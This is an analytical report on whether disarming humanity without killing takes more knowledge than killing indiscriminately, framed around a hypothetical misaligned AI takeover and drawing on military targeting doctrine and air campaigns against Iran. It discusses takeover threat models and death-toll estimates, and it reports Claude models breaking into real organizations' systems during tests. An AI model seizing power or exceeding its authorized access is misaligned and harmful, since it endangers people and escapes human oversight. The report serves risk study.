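# Selective disabling of human capacities versus indiscriminate killing

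## What is being compared, and why does it matter for AI?

An old question about war is whether it is harder to take away people's power to resist than to kill them. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) also ask it because they want to know what an AI system would do if it tried to overpower humanity and people resisted. It could disable people's means of fighting back and leave them alive, or it could kill people indiscriminately, whether or not they resist.

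Selective disabling means removing a chosen capacity that people need in order to resist, while leaving those people alive. For example, soldiers might break into a town's armory at night and take every rifle without hurting any of the townspeople.

An indiscriminate means is a means of harm whose effects nobody can confine to chosen people or things. Biological weapons are the standard example. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* that an attacker may aim such a weapon at soldiers, but after the launch its effects "escape from the control of the launcher" and may strike soldiers and civilians alike. The customary law rule against indiscriminate attacks is a little wider than the term used here, since it also covers attacks that nobody aimed. A gunner who fires an accurate gun blindly into a city breaks the rule, but the gun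 itself is not an indiscriminate means.

In military usage, discrimination means telling intended targets from everything else and confining harm to them, which indiscriminate means of killing do not do. Discrimination requires judgment about the particular situation. In a position paper on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) holds that the laws of war presuppose this judgment. It adds that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning changes how it works after activation and its user can no longer predict what it will do.

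Attacks on the same type of target can be either selective disabling or indiscriminate killing. Cutting the power to one radar station for an hour disables the station, but cutting it to a whole country for a year would kill a great many people indiscriminately, even if the attacker only wanted to disable the radar.

### Misaligned AI, takeover and extinction

An AI system is aligned with its developers when it pursues the objectives they intend. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system misaligned when it pursues unintended objectives. In this report, misaligned AI means a system whose goals neither its developers nor its users intended. A system can meet this definition without hating people or having any feelings.

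A mild example comes from four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic, the company that makes the models, published an assessment of the incidents in September 2026. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and continued the task. The models were not seeking power, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the company was most concerned by the recklessness of one model, Claude Mythos 5.

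In an AI takeover, AI systems seize effectively all power from humans against their will. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes this from cases where a group of people could use AI to seize power over everyone else, or where AI could make the world so complex that nobody can steer it any longer. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, also excludes power that people hand over in trades, provided the AI largely keeps its side of the deal.

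Disempowerment is the lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and their colleagues, who describe disempowered humans as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes." Extinction, the death of every human being, brings disempowerment more or less by definition, but disempowerment could happen with eight billion people still alive.

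Experts disagree about whether any of this is likely. Some cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) find human extinction plausible, while others think that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of traits such as deception and self-preservation and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible." That rating reflects the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. The systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier and are well behind today's. The comparison between disabling and killing is about what would happen if a misaligned AI did try to do either.

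### How people can lose power and live

Bales separates two kinds of power that people conflate when they talk about AI "taking power." Power over people is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they would not otherwise do. Power to do things is the capacity for a broad range of actions. Bales is most interested in one part of this second kind, the capacity to build a good life, which includes getting food and shelter, forming friendships, and doing something worthwhile.

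Power over others can be harmless, as when a good basketball coach decides how the team trains, with the team's consent and for its benefit. Bales calls such power domination when it is illegitimate, and in domination one side's gain is always the other side's loss. Power to do things can increase for several people at once. A researcher who cures cancer becomes richer and can do more, and the patients can do more too.

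This matters because the usual argument that AI will seek power is about power to do things. Money, computers and energy help with almost any goal, so systems with many different goals would have reason to acquire them. It doesn't follow that people lose anything. Bales argues that something more has to happen first, such as the AI taking resources that people need, or wanting power over people to use their labor or to stop them from shutting it down.

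People can lose power without losing all of it. Bales distinguishes incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent daily lives, from disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over where civilization goes. He imagines humanity keeping most of the Earth's resources and living well on them while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. In the mildest form of selective disabling, an AI might remove the threat that people pose just by restricting "access to a small number of dangerous technologies," much as governments already do with individuals.

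Selective disabling might not stay limited. Bales points out that an AI with long-term, large-scale goals could see even minor human interference as a threat and restrict far more than a few technologies.

The choice between disabling people and killing them to end their resistance arises only if the AI's strength falls within a certain range. A system much weaker than humanity cannot disarm anybody. One that is vastly stronger faces little threat from people and so has little reason to disarm them, or to kill them for its own safety, though it might still kill them as a side effect of something else. Bales calls the range between these extremes the Goldilocks zone and leaves open whether it exists. If AI improves fairly continuously, it should pass through the zone at some point, but any system able to overpower people may already be too capable for their resistance to matter.

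### Weapons, compute, energy and coordination

Weapons let people destroy what an AI depends on, or threaten to, and the threat may matter more. Bales suggests that if humanity kept enough highly destructive weapons that could survive a first attack, even a purely self-interested AI might leave people enough of the Earth to live on, because the risk of retaliation would outweigh the gain from taking it.

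Compute means the chips and data centers used to train and run AI systems. People under attack would need it to run AI on their own side. Bales expects that they would turn to whatever systems they still controlled, and that even inferior ones could narrow the gap. But the hostile AI needs compute too. Michael Vermeer's RAND report *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three drastic responses to a rogue AI spread around the world: specialized "tool AI"; a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which damages electronics over a wide area; and a shutdown of the global internet. The pulse and the shutdown would hurt the AI by wrecking or cutting off machines that people also rely on. An AI that wanted to deprive people of compute would face the same difficulty, since it would have to spare the machines it was running on.

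The other three capacities depend on energy, since arms factories, data centers and telephone networks all stop without it. Disabling energy would also kill people more easily than disabling any of the other three, because hospitals and water pumps need it too. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin counts electric grids among humanity's defenses, alongside armies, hospitals and manufacturing supply chains, and expects people to become vastly more vulnerable once these fail.

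Coordination is people's ability to find out what is happening, agree on it and act together. Philosophers call something close to it power-with. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played a committee of the US National Security Council that had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need that emerged was attribution, or working out who was behind the attack, because the international response would depend on the answer. Even many armies are a weak defense if they suspect one another. Coordination is also the least tangible of the four, because it depends on trust between governments rather than on physical things like weapons.

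### More force, more time or more knowledge

"Harder" can mean that a course of action takes more force, more time or more knowledge, and a course can be harder in one way and easier in another. Clearing a wood takes more labor than felling the one diseased tree in it, but felling that tree requires knowing which one is sick. Selective disabling can likewise take less force than indiscriminate killing but more knowledge.

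It is harder to say which approach takes less time. Carrying off the town's rifles may take one night, but the surviving townspeople include gunsmiths and may be armed again within a year. Military planners call the repair, replacement or recovery of a disabled capacity "reconstitution". An attacker who spares people has to keep watching them and may have to strike again.

The argument about selective disabling is mainly about what an attacker would need to know, as the armory raid shows. The raiders must know that the town's strength lies in those rifles and not in shotguns hanging in the farmhouses. They must also know where the rifles are. If the town moved them last week, the raid fails however well the raiders carry it out. The distance between where a target is believed to be and where it is is called location error. The raiders must know what else depends on the rifles, because if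 the town hunts its winter meat with them, the raid starves the people the raiders meant to spare. Afterward, they must find out whether the raid worked, which the military calls damage assessment, since the town can still fight if they overlooked one crate in a cellar.

Someone who set out to kill the whole town with a disease could skip most of these questions. They would still need knowledge of the disease itself, which may be very hard to get. The claim at issue is that killing indiscriminately requires much less knowledge of the target than disabling people selectively.

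Situational understanding here means a correct and current grasp of what a thing is, who depends on it and what follows from losing it. It differs from situational awareness, which in AI research means a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. In Anthropic's four incidents, however, Claude models discounted evidence that the systems they were attacking were real, and still broke into them. Four break-ins are weak evidence about anything as large as a takeover, but they show that an AI can do real damage to security before it properly understands what it is attacking.

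### What depends on the answer

If selective disabling takes more knowledge than indiscriminate killing, comparatively weak AI systems could become able to kill on a large scale before any AI could disarm people without killing them. If disarming people is easier, an AI might take control with few deaths, and safeguards designed to detect only mass-casualty weapons would miss it.

The answer also affects how many people would die in a takeover. Current estimates are guesses and vary widely. Greenblatt, who calls his notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, expects about half of all people to die if misaligned AIs take over. Levin's figures imply around 89 percent. A commenter on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* put the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50 percent than to 99. Killing everyone is a further step, and a RAND scientist argues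 in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it would be hard.

Part of the disagreement is about what an AI would want, which no study of targeting can settle. An AI that cared very slightly about human life might use a few resources to keep people alive once it had won. Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, doubts that such a slight preference would stop it from killing people where killing improved its chance of winning, and he thinks weaker AIs would have more need to kill. The AI's choice would therefore also depend on how hard it is to disarm people without killing them, because that affects how much killing would improve its chance of winning.

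## Why might sparing people take more knowledge than killing them?

An attacker who wants to disable a capacity and leave people alive has to get a series of things right:

1. Identify what the capacity depends on.
2. Locate it.
3. Confirm that it is still there.
4. Hit it and nothing else.
5. Check whether it has stopped working.
6. Repeat all this when people rebuild it.

Doing five of these steps well does not make up for failing at the other one. For example, a precisely delivered bomb disarms nobody if it was aimed at the wrong warehouse.

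An indiscriminate attacker can skip most of the chain. Someone trying to kill a whole town has no bystanders to spare and only has to know roughly where people live, which a map shows. Checking the result still matters because survivors may fight on, but the dead cannot rebuild. The chain covers only knowledge of the target, not of how to make the weapon.

### What armies have to find out

Armed forces have worked through this chain for decades, and their manuals show what each step requires. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists six steps for targets that turn up at short notice: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means identifying and locating it precisely enough to attack it. If the sensors lose track of it, the staff have to fix it again and may have to find it again.

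It is usually harder to work out what a thing does than what it looks like. The Air Force warns that a target's function is often hard to discern because nobody can observe it directly, so analysts may have to speculate. Most cases are difficult, but some are easy. For example, a missile battery without its fire control radar probably can't work properly.

An attacker who wants to spare people also has to learn about things that are not targets. Air Force staff keep a list of places they must not strike, such as hospitals and religious buildings. They also have to consider how cutting power to an airbase would affect a town on the same grid.

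Damage assessment staff normally report on physical damage within a day of getting the information, but they typically need weeks to months to work out what the damage did to a whole system. By then people may have moved production somewhere else.

The manuals probably overstate what an AI would need. Part of the work before an attack is legal review and getting a commander's approval. A system that answered to nobody could skip both, but it would still have to find out what was at the target.

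In practice, militaries have often struggled most with finding targets. A former US commander wrote in Breaking Defense (2021) that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the military had enough weapons to strike terrorist groups. Its main weakness was that it could not identify, find and track them well enough to justify a strike. In *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, a 2026 paper from the London think tank RUSI, Tollast, Sylvia and Savill single out sensing, finding and prioritizing targets as challenges for British forces in a near-future war with Russia.

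In *The Logic of Violence*, the political scientist Kalyvas asks why armed groups in civil wars kill indiscriminately even though it tends to drive civilians to the other side. He argues that indiscriminate violence takes far fewer resources than selective violence, and that "one cannot discriminate without the information to discriminate." A Filipino described the US Army of the early twentieth century as a "blind giant", strong enough to destroy its enemy but unable to find him. Rebels usually know more than the government about the villages they control, and they tend to be more selective. But they too kill indiscriminately where they lack information, such as in cities where they have little presence. Kalyvas takes this as a sign that information explains the pattern better than ideology.

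There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on Kalyvas's evidence. The armed groups he studied were selecting people, who can hide among other people in a way that a factory can't. They also wanted to rule the survivors, so they had a reason to become more selective over time. Finally, Kalyvas sets aside campaigns of extermination, the case that matters most here. Still, the link between poor information and indiscriminate killing recurs in most of the dozens of conflicts he draws on, which span several continents.

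### Trading knowledge for a larger radius

Weapons analysts have a textbook formula for the chance of destroying a target with one shot. Washburn (2002), in *Notes on Firing Theory*, derives it for an idealized weapon that destroys everything within a fixed radius and nothing beyond it:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

P is the probability of destroying the target and R is the radius of effect. C is the circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the shots land. If R equals C, P is one half, as the definition of CEP requires. If R is twice C, the exponent is 4 and P is 1 − 1/16, or about 94 percent.

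The formula assumes that shots scatter around the target in a bell curve, equally in every direction. Washburn notes that people also use it where this is at best approximately true.

The formula also assumes that the target is where the attacker thinks it is. To allow for location error, let T be the radius around the believed position within which the target lies half the time. According to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998), the total error is a statistical combination of the location error and the weapon's own error. When the two are independent, their variances add, so √(C² + T²) replaces C in the formula.

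Suppose a weapon has a radius of effect of 20 meters and a CEP of 10 meters. If the attacker knows the target's exact location, the chance of success is 94 percent. With a location error of 100 meters, the combined error is 100.5 meters and the chance falls to about 3 percent. The round numbers in this example and those below are made up and describe no real weapon or target.

For several location errors, the table gives the chance, the radius that would restore it to 94 percent, and the number of people inside that radius in a city with 5,000 people per square kilometer.

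| Location error (T) | Chance of success with a 20 m radius | Radius that restores 94% | People within that radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 94% | 20 m | 6 |
| 10 m | 75% | 28 m | 13 |
| 25 m | 32% | 54 m | 46 |
| 100 m | 3% | 201 m | 635 |

In the last row, the chance would still be about 3 percent even if every shot landed exactly on the aim point, because the aim point is wrong. The attacker can either find out where the target is or use a radius ten times larger, which covers a hundred times the area. By Washburn's rule for blast weapons, ten times the radius takes a thousand times the explosive energy. An attacker with that much energy can do without the knowledge, but would put about 630 more people inside the circle.

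The attacker could also fire more of the small weapons. The 201-meter circle has the area of 101 small ones, but 101 shots at the same point would succeed only about one time in ten, because they would share the location error and land, in Washburn's words, "tightly grouped" but "in the wrong place." Scattering the shots at random works better. By one of Washburn's approximations, though, getting back to a 94 percent chance of success would take about 430 shots spread over a circle with a radius of about 220 meters, which is hardly more selective than the single large weapon.

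*Integrated Fire Support in the Battlespace* (2004), a Defense Science Board study for the Pentagon, used a standard military model to estimate how many unguided artillery rounds are needed against trucks parked in a 300-by-100-meter area. Suppressing a group of six trucks, meaning stopping the unit from working normally, took 18 rounds. Damaging or destroying one truck on its own took 868. The Board concluded that massed fire does not require a precise target location, while reliably destroying a single target requires both a precise location and a precise weapon.

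The comparison isn't quite fair, since suppressing a unit is easier than destroying a truck. The main problem here was also the guns' inaccuracy, not the truck's location. Even with perfect knowledge of where the single truck was, destroying it still took 520 rounds in the model. An observer who watched where the shells fell and corrected the aim helped most, cutting the number to 45. Those corrections also depend on knowledge, but the attacker gets it by watching the shells land rather than from a map.

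According to the Board, an attacker using guided weapons must know the target's location to within 10 meters. Twenty years ago, airborne, vehicle-mounted and hand-carried sensors had errors of tens to hundreds of meters, so an error of 100 meters was ordinary for forces in the field.

Cities are at the other extreme, since their locations are known and they are too big to miss. Washburn illustrates this with the nuclear arsenals of the 1970s. One 1974 estimate, using a measure that gives great weight to accuracy, put the United States at 22,000 and the Soviet Union at 4,000. The Soviet Union was ahead when measured by the total area each arsenal could destroy. Washburn concludes that the American arsenal was more effective against missile silos and the Soviet one against cities, where the scatter of individual shots hardly matters.

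### "If you know where it is, you can kill it"

The political scientists Lieber and Press (2016), in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, argue that the United States should keep nuclear weapons suited to destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons. Some of their critics replied that it doesn't need nuclear weapons for this, because conventional weapons are now so accurate that all that matters is knowing where the target is. Without that knowledge, they said, even a nuclear weapon won't help.

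If the critics were right, an attacker could not make up for knowing less by using a weapon with a larger radius. The larger weapon would require the same knowledge and would only kill more people.

Lieber and Press argue that a larger explosion leaves room for error. The most powerful conventional bombs have the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, and the least powerful American nuclear weapon has the force of about 300 tons. Since the destructive radius grows roughly with the cube root of the force, the nuclear weapon reaches about 4.5 times as far. The larger radius can make up for bad weather, guidance jamming, or a target that has moved since it was last seen.

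Each side is right in some cases. A larger weapon can make up for a lack of knowledge when the attacker has a rough idea of where the target is. Multiplying the 20-meter radius in the earlier example by 4.5 gives 90 meters. If the location error is 100 meters, the formula gives a 43 percent chance of success with the larger radius, up from 3 percent, with no additional knowledge. If the error is a kilometer, the chance with the larger radius is still below 1 percent, and the critics are right that size doesn't help. They are also right when the attacker knows the location exactly, because the small weapon already succeeds 94 percent of the time. How rough the attacker's idea of the location can be depends on how large a weapon the attacker is able and willing to use.

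A larger radius doesn't always mean more deaths. Lieber and Press suggest that low-yield nuclear weapons exploding high above the ground could cover enough area to hit mobile missiles without creating fallout. Over an empty desert, a radius of 200 meters may kill only the missile crew. A larger radius kills more people when the targets are among them, as rifles, data centers and telephone exchanges often are. It is harder to say whether anybody could disable a whole nuclear arsenal without mass deaths, because that involves many targets at once.

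### Getting everything on the list

Most capacities depend on many things, so an attacker who does very well against each of them can still fail overall. If an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 targets, and the chances are independent, the probability of destroying all 200 is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13 percent. On average, two targets survive. A 90 percent chance of destroying them all would require about a 99.95 percent chance against each.

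That calculation assumes that the attacker has a complete list. If each target also has a 1 percent chance of being missing from the list, the probability of destroying everything falls below 2 percent. If the attacker has overlooked a target, the probability is zero, however good the weapons are.

An attacker does much better by checking which targets survived and firing at those again, which Washburn calls "shoot-look-shoot." After one more round, the chance of having destroyed all 200 is about 98 percent, using about 202 shots on average. An attacker who couldn't see the results would have to fire twice at every target, using 400 shots, to do as well. But the second shot helps only if the first missed by chance. If the target wasn't where the attacker believed, the second will miss for the same reason. The people under attack can also hide or use whatever they have left between rounds.

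In reality the chances are rarely independent, because one mistake can affect many targets. The 1998 Air Force guide separates random errors from systematic errors and blunders. Its discussion of maps suggests that a systematic error might arise when staff fail to convert coordinates from one reference system to another, which would put every target in the wrong place.

Shared errors of this kind can help or hurt the attacker. If the 1 percent risk in the 200-target example came entirely from a single mistake that would spoil every shot, the attacker would destroy everything 99 percent of the time and nothing 1 percent of the time. The average number of survivors would still be two, but the chance of complete success would rise from 13 percent to 99 percent. An attacker who needs to destroy every target would therefore prefer shared errors, but would have to accept a 1 percent chance of starting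 a war and disabling nothing. With independent errors, that chance is practically zero.

The same list is less of a problem for an attacker willing to kill everyone nearby, because one large weapon can cover several targets, including some the attacker didn't know about. But survivors are still a problem for mass killing if the aim is to leave nobody able to resist.

### How much information a target list contains

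The knowledge in a target list can be measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Suppose a country has a million buildings and 100 of them matter. Picking out the right 100 takes about 1,470 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible lists of 100 buildings. That is less than 200 bytes, or roughly two sentences of plain text. An attacker who means to destroy every building needs no list and so no bits.

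The difference between a selective and an indiscriminate attack is only 1,500 bits of information, which any phone can store, but there is no easy way to make sure those bits are correct.

The rarer an attacker's targets are, the more accurately the attacker must tell them apart from everything else. Suppose that 100 buildings in a million are important, and the attacker has a method that recognizes 99 percent of them and wrongly flags only 1 percent of the rest. The method flags 99 important buildings and 9,999 others, so only about one flagged building in a hundred is a real target. For half of the flagged buildings to be real targets, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

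The list also goes out of date. If 2 percent of the sites move each week, about 18 of the 100 entries will be wrong after ten weeks. People who know that somebody is looking for them will move more often. The attacker has to keep updating the same 1,500 bits for as long as it wants to use them.

Some of the information also exists only in people's heads. Kalyvas finds that armed groups learn who is working against them mainly from civilians, who cooperate mostly where the group already has enough control to protect them. An armed group can find a power station in a satellite photograph, but it depends more on local cooperation to learn which engineer can restart the station or where a village has buried its rifles.

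### Where the argument weakens

The argument is weakest when a capacity is concentrated in a few large, well-known, fixed sites. On the first night of the 1991 Gulf War, an American aircraft hit Baghdad's main telephone exchange with a single laser-guided bomb. *The Evolution of Precision Strike* (Watts, 2013) uses this example to distinguish attacks on fixed targets from attacks on moving ones. Intelligence staff had already identified the exchange, so the pilot only had to fly there, find it and guide the bomb. Watts points out that American bombers chose and attacked targets in essentially the same way in the Second World War. Attacking a moving target requires a network that can find it and pass on its position almost in real time.

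Weapons have long been accurate enough to hit targets like the exchange, so accuracy is not the obstacle. According to figures Watts cites, the US Air Force dropped nearly 10,500 laser-guided bombs in Southeast Asia between February 1972 and February 1973, and more than 5,100 were direct hits.

When a capacity is concentrated, an attacker also has fewer targets to destroy. If the chance of destroying each target is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all of them is 13 percent with 200 targets and 90 percent with 10. An attacker might then be able to disable the capacity with mostly public knowledge, and would gain little from a blunter weapon.

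An attacker can know where a building is without knowing what else depends on it. A large, central facility usually serves many people, and an attacker who wants them to survive has to know what they will do without it. Public knowledge of locations removes the need to find and track the target, but it helps much less with identifying what matters or sparing everyone else.

The argument also weakens if disabling most of a capacity is enough. Suppose the attacker has only a 90 percent chance of destroying each of the 200 targets. It has almost no chance of destroying them all, but it will destroy at least 170 about 99 percent of the time if the errors are independent. An army that loses 85 percent of its ammunition depots is in serious difficulty, and the attacker can achieve this with weapons and intelligence well short of perfect. Errors in the list also matter less, because a few overlooked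 depots won't change the outcome.

How thoroughly an AI would need to disable people's weapons depends on what the remaining weapons could do. A few rifles would not stop an AI that controlled everything else, but a few nuclear weapons could destroy whatever it runs on.

An attacker also needs less advance knowledge if the weapon can find the target itself. The Defense Science Board recommended this for tanks and other moving targets, with a sensor that picks out the target in the last part of the flight and a data link that sends back pictures to help assess damage. Errors in the target's estimated location then matter less, because the weapon only has to get close enough for its sensor to detect the target. The weapon must still distinguish a tank from a tractor, so the attacker has to build in that knowledge before firing.

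The argument that sparing people takes more knowledge than killing them applies best to capacities that are scattered, mobile, hidden, and dangerous even if only a few pieces survive. Mobile missile launchers such as Iran's come close to this description, although a surviving launcher is less dangerous than a surviving nuclear weapon. Against such targets, the attacker needs nearly every step of the operation to work nearly every time, and must keep all of its information current while the other side tries to spoil it.

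## How completely have air strikes disarmed an opponent?

Air forces need far fewer bombs to knock out a target than they used to. In 1944, knocking out one significant German target took an average of 1,000 sorties by B-17 bombers and nearly 2.5 million pounds of unguided bombs, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Understanding the Past, Present, and Future of U.S. Precision Strike* (2015). In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a B-2 bomber could reliably do the same with one 2,000-pound guided bomb, about 1/1,250 of the weight, and then attack up to fifteen more targets on the same flight.

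Disarming an opponent has not become easier to nearly the same degree. In 2025 and 2026 the United States and Israel used some of the world's most accurate weapons against Iran's nuclear program and then its missiles, but Iran kept a large part of both.

### From area bombing to guided bombs

In 1941 British crews bombed Germany at night and mostly believed they were finding their targets. That August a civil servant, David Butt, checked their reports against photographs from the aircraft. Only about a third of the crews who said they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it, and over the smoggy Ruhr only about a tenth had. Because crews couldn't locate a factory precisely enough to hit it at night, Bomber Command turned mainly to attacking whole cities early in 1942, since they were large enough to hit.

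American crews targeted particular factories by day. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, an official study of the bombing, estimated in 1945 that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at such targets landed within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. Its staff also estimated that Allied bombing had killed about 300,000 German civilians.

Allied bombing killed many people and destroyed many buildings, but it did surprisingly little to disarm Germany before the last year of the war. German factories built almost 40,000 military aircraft in 1944, about two and a half times as many as in 1942, partly because managers dispersed production and moved machine tools out of wrecked buildings. The raids on synthetic fuel plants worked much better, cutting output by about 95 percent between the spring and September of 1944. Those plants were few, large and impossible to move, and bombers attacked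 them again as workers made repairs.

Guided bombs largely solved the problem of hitting a known building. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117 stealth aircraft flew 2 percent of the sorties but struck 40 percent of the strategic targets, with a hit rate of 80 percent, according to figures Watts collects. Guided weapons made up less than 8 percent of the munitions in that air campaign and more than 60 percent in the 2003 campaign.

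Finding and identifying targets remained hard. In 1991 American forces had virtually no success in destroying Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers, even when a launcher had just revealed its position by firing near an aircraft. Fixed targets could also be hard to identify. On February 13, 1991, two laser-guided bombs accurately hit their intended target, a building in the Amiriyah district of Baghdad that American planners took for a command bunker. Hundreds of civilians were sheltering inside, and most of them died.

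Still, the 1991 campaign killed far fewer civilians than the bombing of Germany. The human rights group Middle East Watch put direct civilian deaths from the air war at 2,500 to 3,000 at most, about a hundredth of the German figure. This comparison overstates how much guided bombs reduced civilian deaths, because the Allies bombed Germany for more than five years and Iraq for six weeks, and most of the bombs dropped on Iraq were unguided.

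### Iran's nuclear sites, 2025

In June 2025, nine days into an Israeli air campaign, American bombers attacked the Iranian nuclear sites at Fordo, Natanz and Isfahan, whose locations were well known. The White House said the bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs, which can penetrate deep underground, and that all of them hit their targets.

President Trump called the sites "totally destroyed," but within days analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's intelligence arm, gave an early estimate that the strikes had set Iran back only a few months. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the estimate for the Associated Press in *Defense Department intelligence report suggests U.S. strikes only set back Iran's nuclear program...*. At Fordo the bombs had collapsed the entrance but not destroyed the underground part of the plant. The analysts also thought that most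 of Iran's centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, had survived.

Other officials gave longer estimates. CIA Director John Ratcliffe said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and on July 2 the Pentagon's spokesman put the setback at one to two years. Within ten days, U.S. officials' estimates had ranged from a few months to a few years.

Part of the reason is that measuring a setback in months means predicting what people will do next, which photographs of the damage can't settle. In *Disruption or Dismantlement*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, suggests that the agencies may have made different assumptions about how Iran would rebuild and relied on different evidence. Israel reportedly had agents on the ground, while the Americans and the UN's nuclear inspectors perhaps gave more weight to satellite images and seismic readings.

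Iran also had 408.6 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, just short of weapons grade. By the inspectors' measure, that was enough for about nine bombs if enriched further. Defense Intelligence Agency analysts believed Iran had moved at least some of it before the attack. Satellites had photographed trucks and bulldozers at Fordo three days earlier. Some of the trucks were probably carrying dirt to seal the tunnel entrances, but outside experts thought others could have taken the uranium away.

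The attackers knew where the building was, but they could not be sure that what they wanted to destroy was still inside. They also lacked a complete list of targets. Iran had been making centrifuges for four years without UN oversight, and had announced a new enrichment site ten days before the American strikes. According to The Insider, the Americans apparently didn't try to reach the most deeply buried parts of Isfahan.

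Vice President Vance argued that the mission had succeeded even if Iran still had the uranium, as long as it could no longer enrich it to 90 percent or turn it into a weapon. This is reasonable in principle, because a capacity that depends on several steps fails when any one of them does. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst, agreed that Iran had lost equipment and people who would be hard to replace, but thought what remained was still "a pretty solid foundation" for a secret program. In May 2026, almost a year later, Washington was still demanding that Iran surrender its uranium, according to *U.S. intelligence says Iran can outlast Trump's Hormuz blockade for months* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

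The twelve-day war of 2025 was more selective than the bombing of the 1940s, but it still killed many civilians. HRANA, an Iranian human rights news agency based in the United States, counted 1,190 dead in Iran. It identified 436 as civilians and 435 as military, and could not classify the other 319. Nearly all of them died in the wider Israeli campaign, which also struck apartment buildings, rather than in the American attack on the three sites.

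### Counting Iran's launchers, 2026

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel began a much larger air campaign, and destroying Iran's ballistic missiles was one of its main aims. President Trump first expected the war to last four to five weeks, according to the Associated Press' *After six months of Iran war, US goals have shifted* (2026). Israel estimated that Iran had about 2,500 ballistic missiles and 470 launchers. The launchers were the obvious target, since there were fewer of them and the missiles could not be fired without them.

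By April 1 American forces had struck more than 12,300 targets of all kinds. American intelligence assessed that roughly half of Iran's launchers and about half of its drones were still intact at that point, Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Israeli officials told them that only 20 to 25 percent of the launchers still worked.

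The two governments were largely counting different things. Israel did not count a launcher as surviving if a strike had collapsed the entrance of the tunnel it was in, but the American count may have included such launchers.

Israel's own figures show how much this matters. They appear in QOSHE's *Buried but not out, Iran's ballistic missiles remain potent threat despite airstrikes* (2026), a copy of a Times of Israel article. Of the 470 launchers, the military believed that it had destroyed about 200 and shut another 80 in tunnels, which left 190 untouched. If the 80 count as disabled, Iran had 40 percent of its launchers left. If they count as intact, it had 57 percent, which is close to the American figure. (Neither way of counting gets down to the 20 to 25 percent that Israeli officials gave CNN.)

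Israeli officers also disagreed with one another. After one week of war, their military said it had put more than 60 percent of the launchers out of action, according to Israel Hayom (2026). In mid-March the estimate rose from 65 to 75 percent in two days, The Jerusalem Post reported. A few days later, after nearly three weeks of bombing, the same newspaper quoted another senior officer who put it at about 60 percent, roughly the same as after the first week.

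Israeli estimates of the damage to Iran's launchers had also conflicted after the war of June 2025. Some officers said that Israel had destroyed half of a prewar total of about 400, and others said two-thirds. Other officials said 80 percent of 500. If that last figure was right, Iran had 100 launchers left that summer and would have needed to add about 370 in eight months to reach the 470 that Israel counted in February 2026. Iran may have built or repaired more than 40 launchers a month. It seems at least as likely that many of the launchers counted as destroyed had not been, or that nobody knew the total. Janes, a defense publisher, noted speculation that two Iranian fighter jets destroyed on camera in 2025 had been unserviceable and left out in the open.

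The Pentagon often used a different measure, the number of missiles Iran fired. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said on March 19 that ballistic missile attacks on American forces had fallen by 90 percent. Fire on Israel also fell, from roughly 80 missiles on the first day to between 10 and 20 a day. The number of missiles fired mattered most to people under attack. But crews also fire less when their launchers are buried, when moving is dangerous, or when they are saving missiles, so a drop in firing doesn't show how many launchers have been destroyed.

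In late March, American intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, Stewart, Ali and colleagues (2026) reported for Reuters in *U.S. Can Only Confirm About a Third of Iran's Missile Arsenal Destroyed*. Strikes had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third.

### Why so many launchers survived

Iran's missile crews were hard to find. The country is about three times the size of France, and its missile forces operate in 31 separate zones. Israel hit many of the larger command centers and staging areas in the first days, and then had to look for small teams. The Israeli military told The Jerusalem Post that one water installation had been quiet for most of the war until a team came out of it and fired. Mobile launchers also fired and drove off before anyone could track them, as Iraq's had in 1991.

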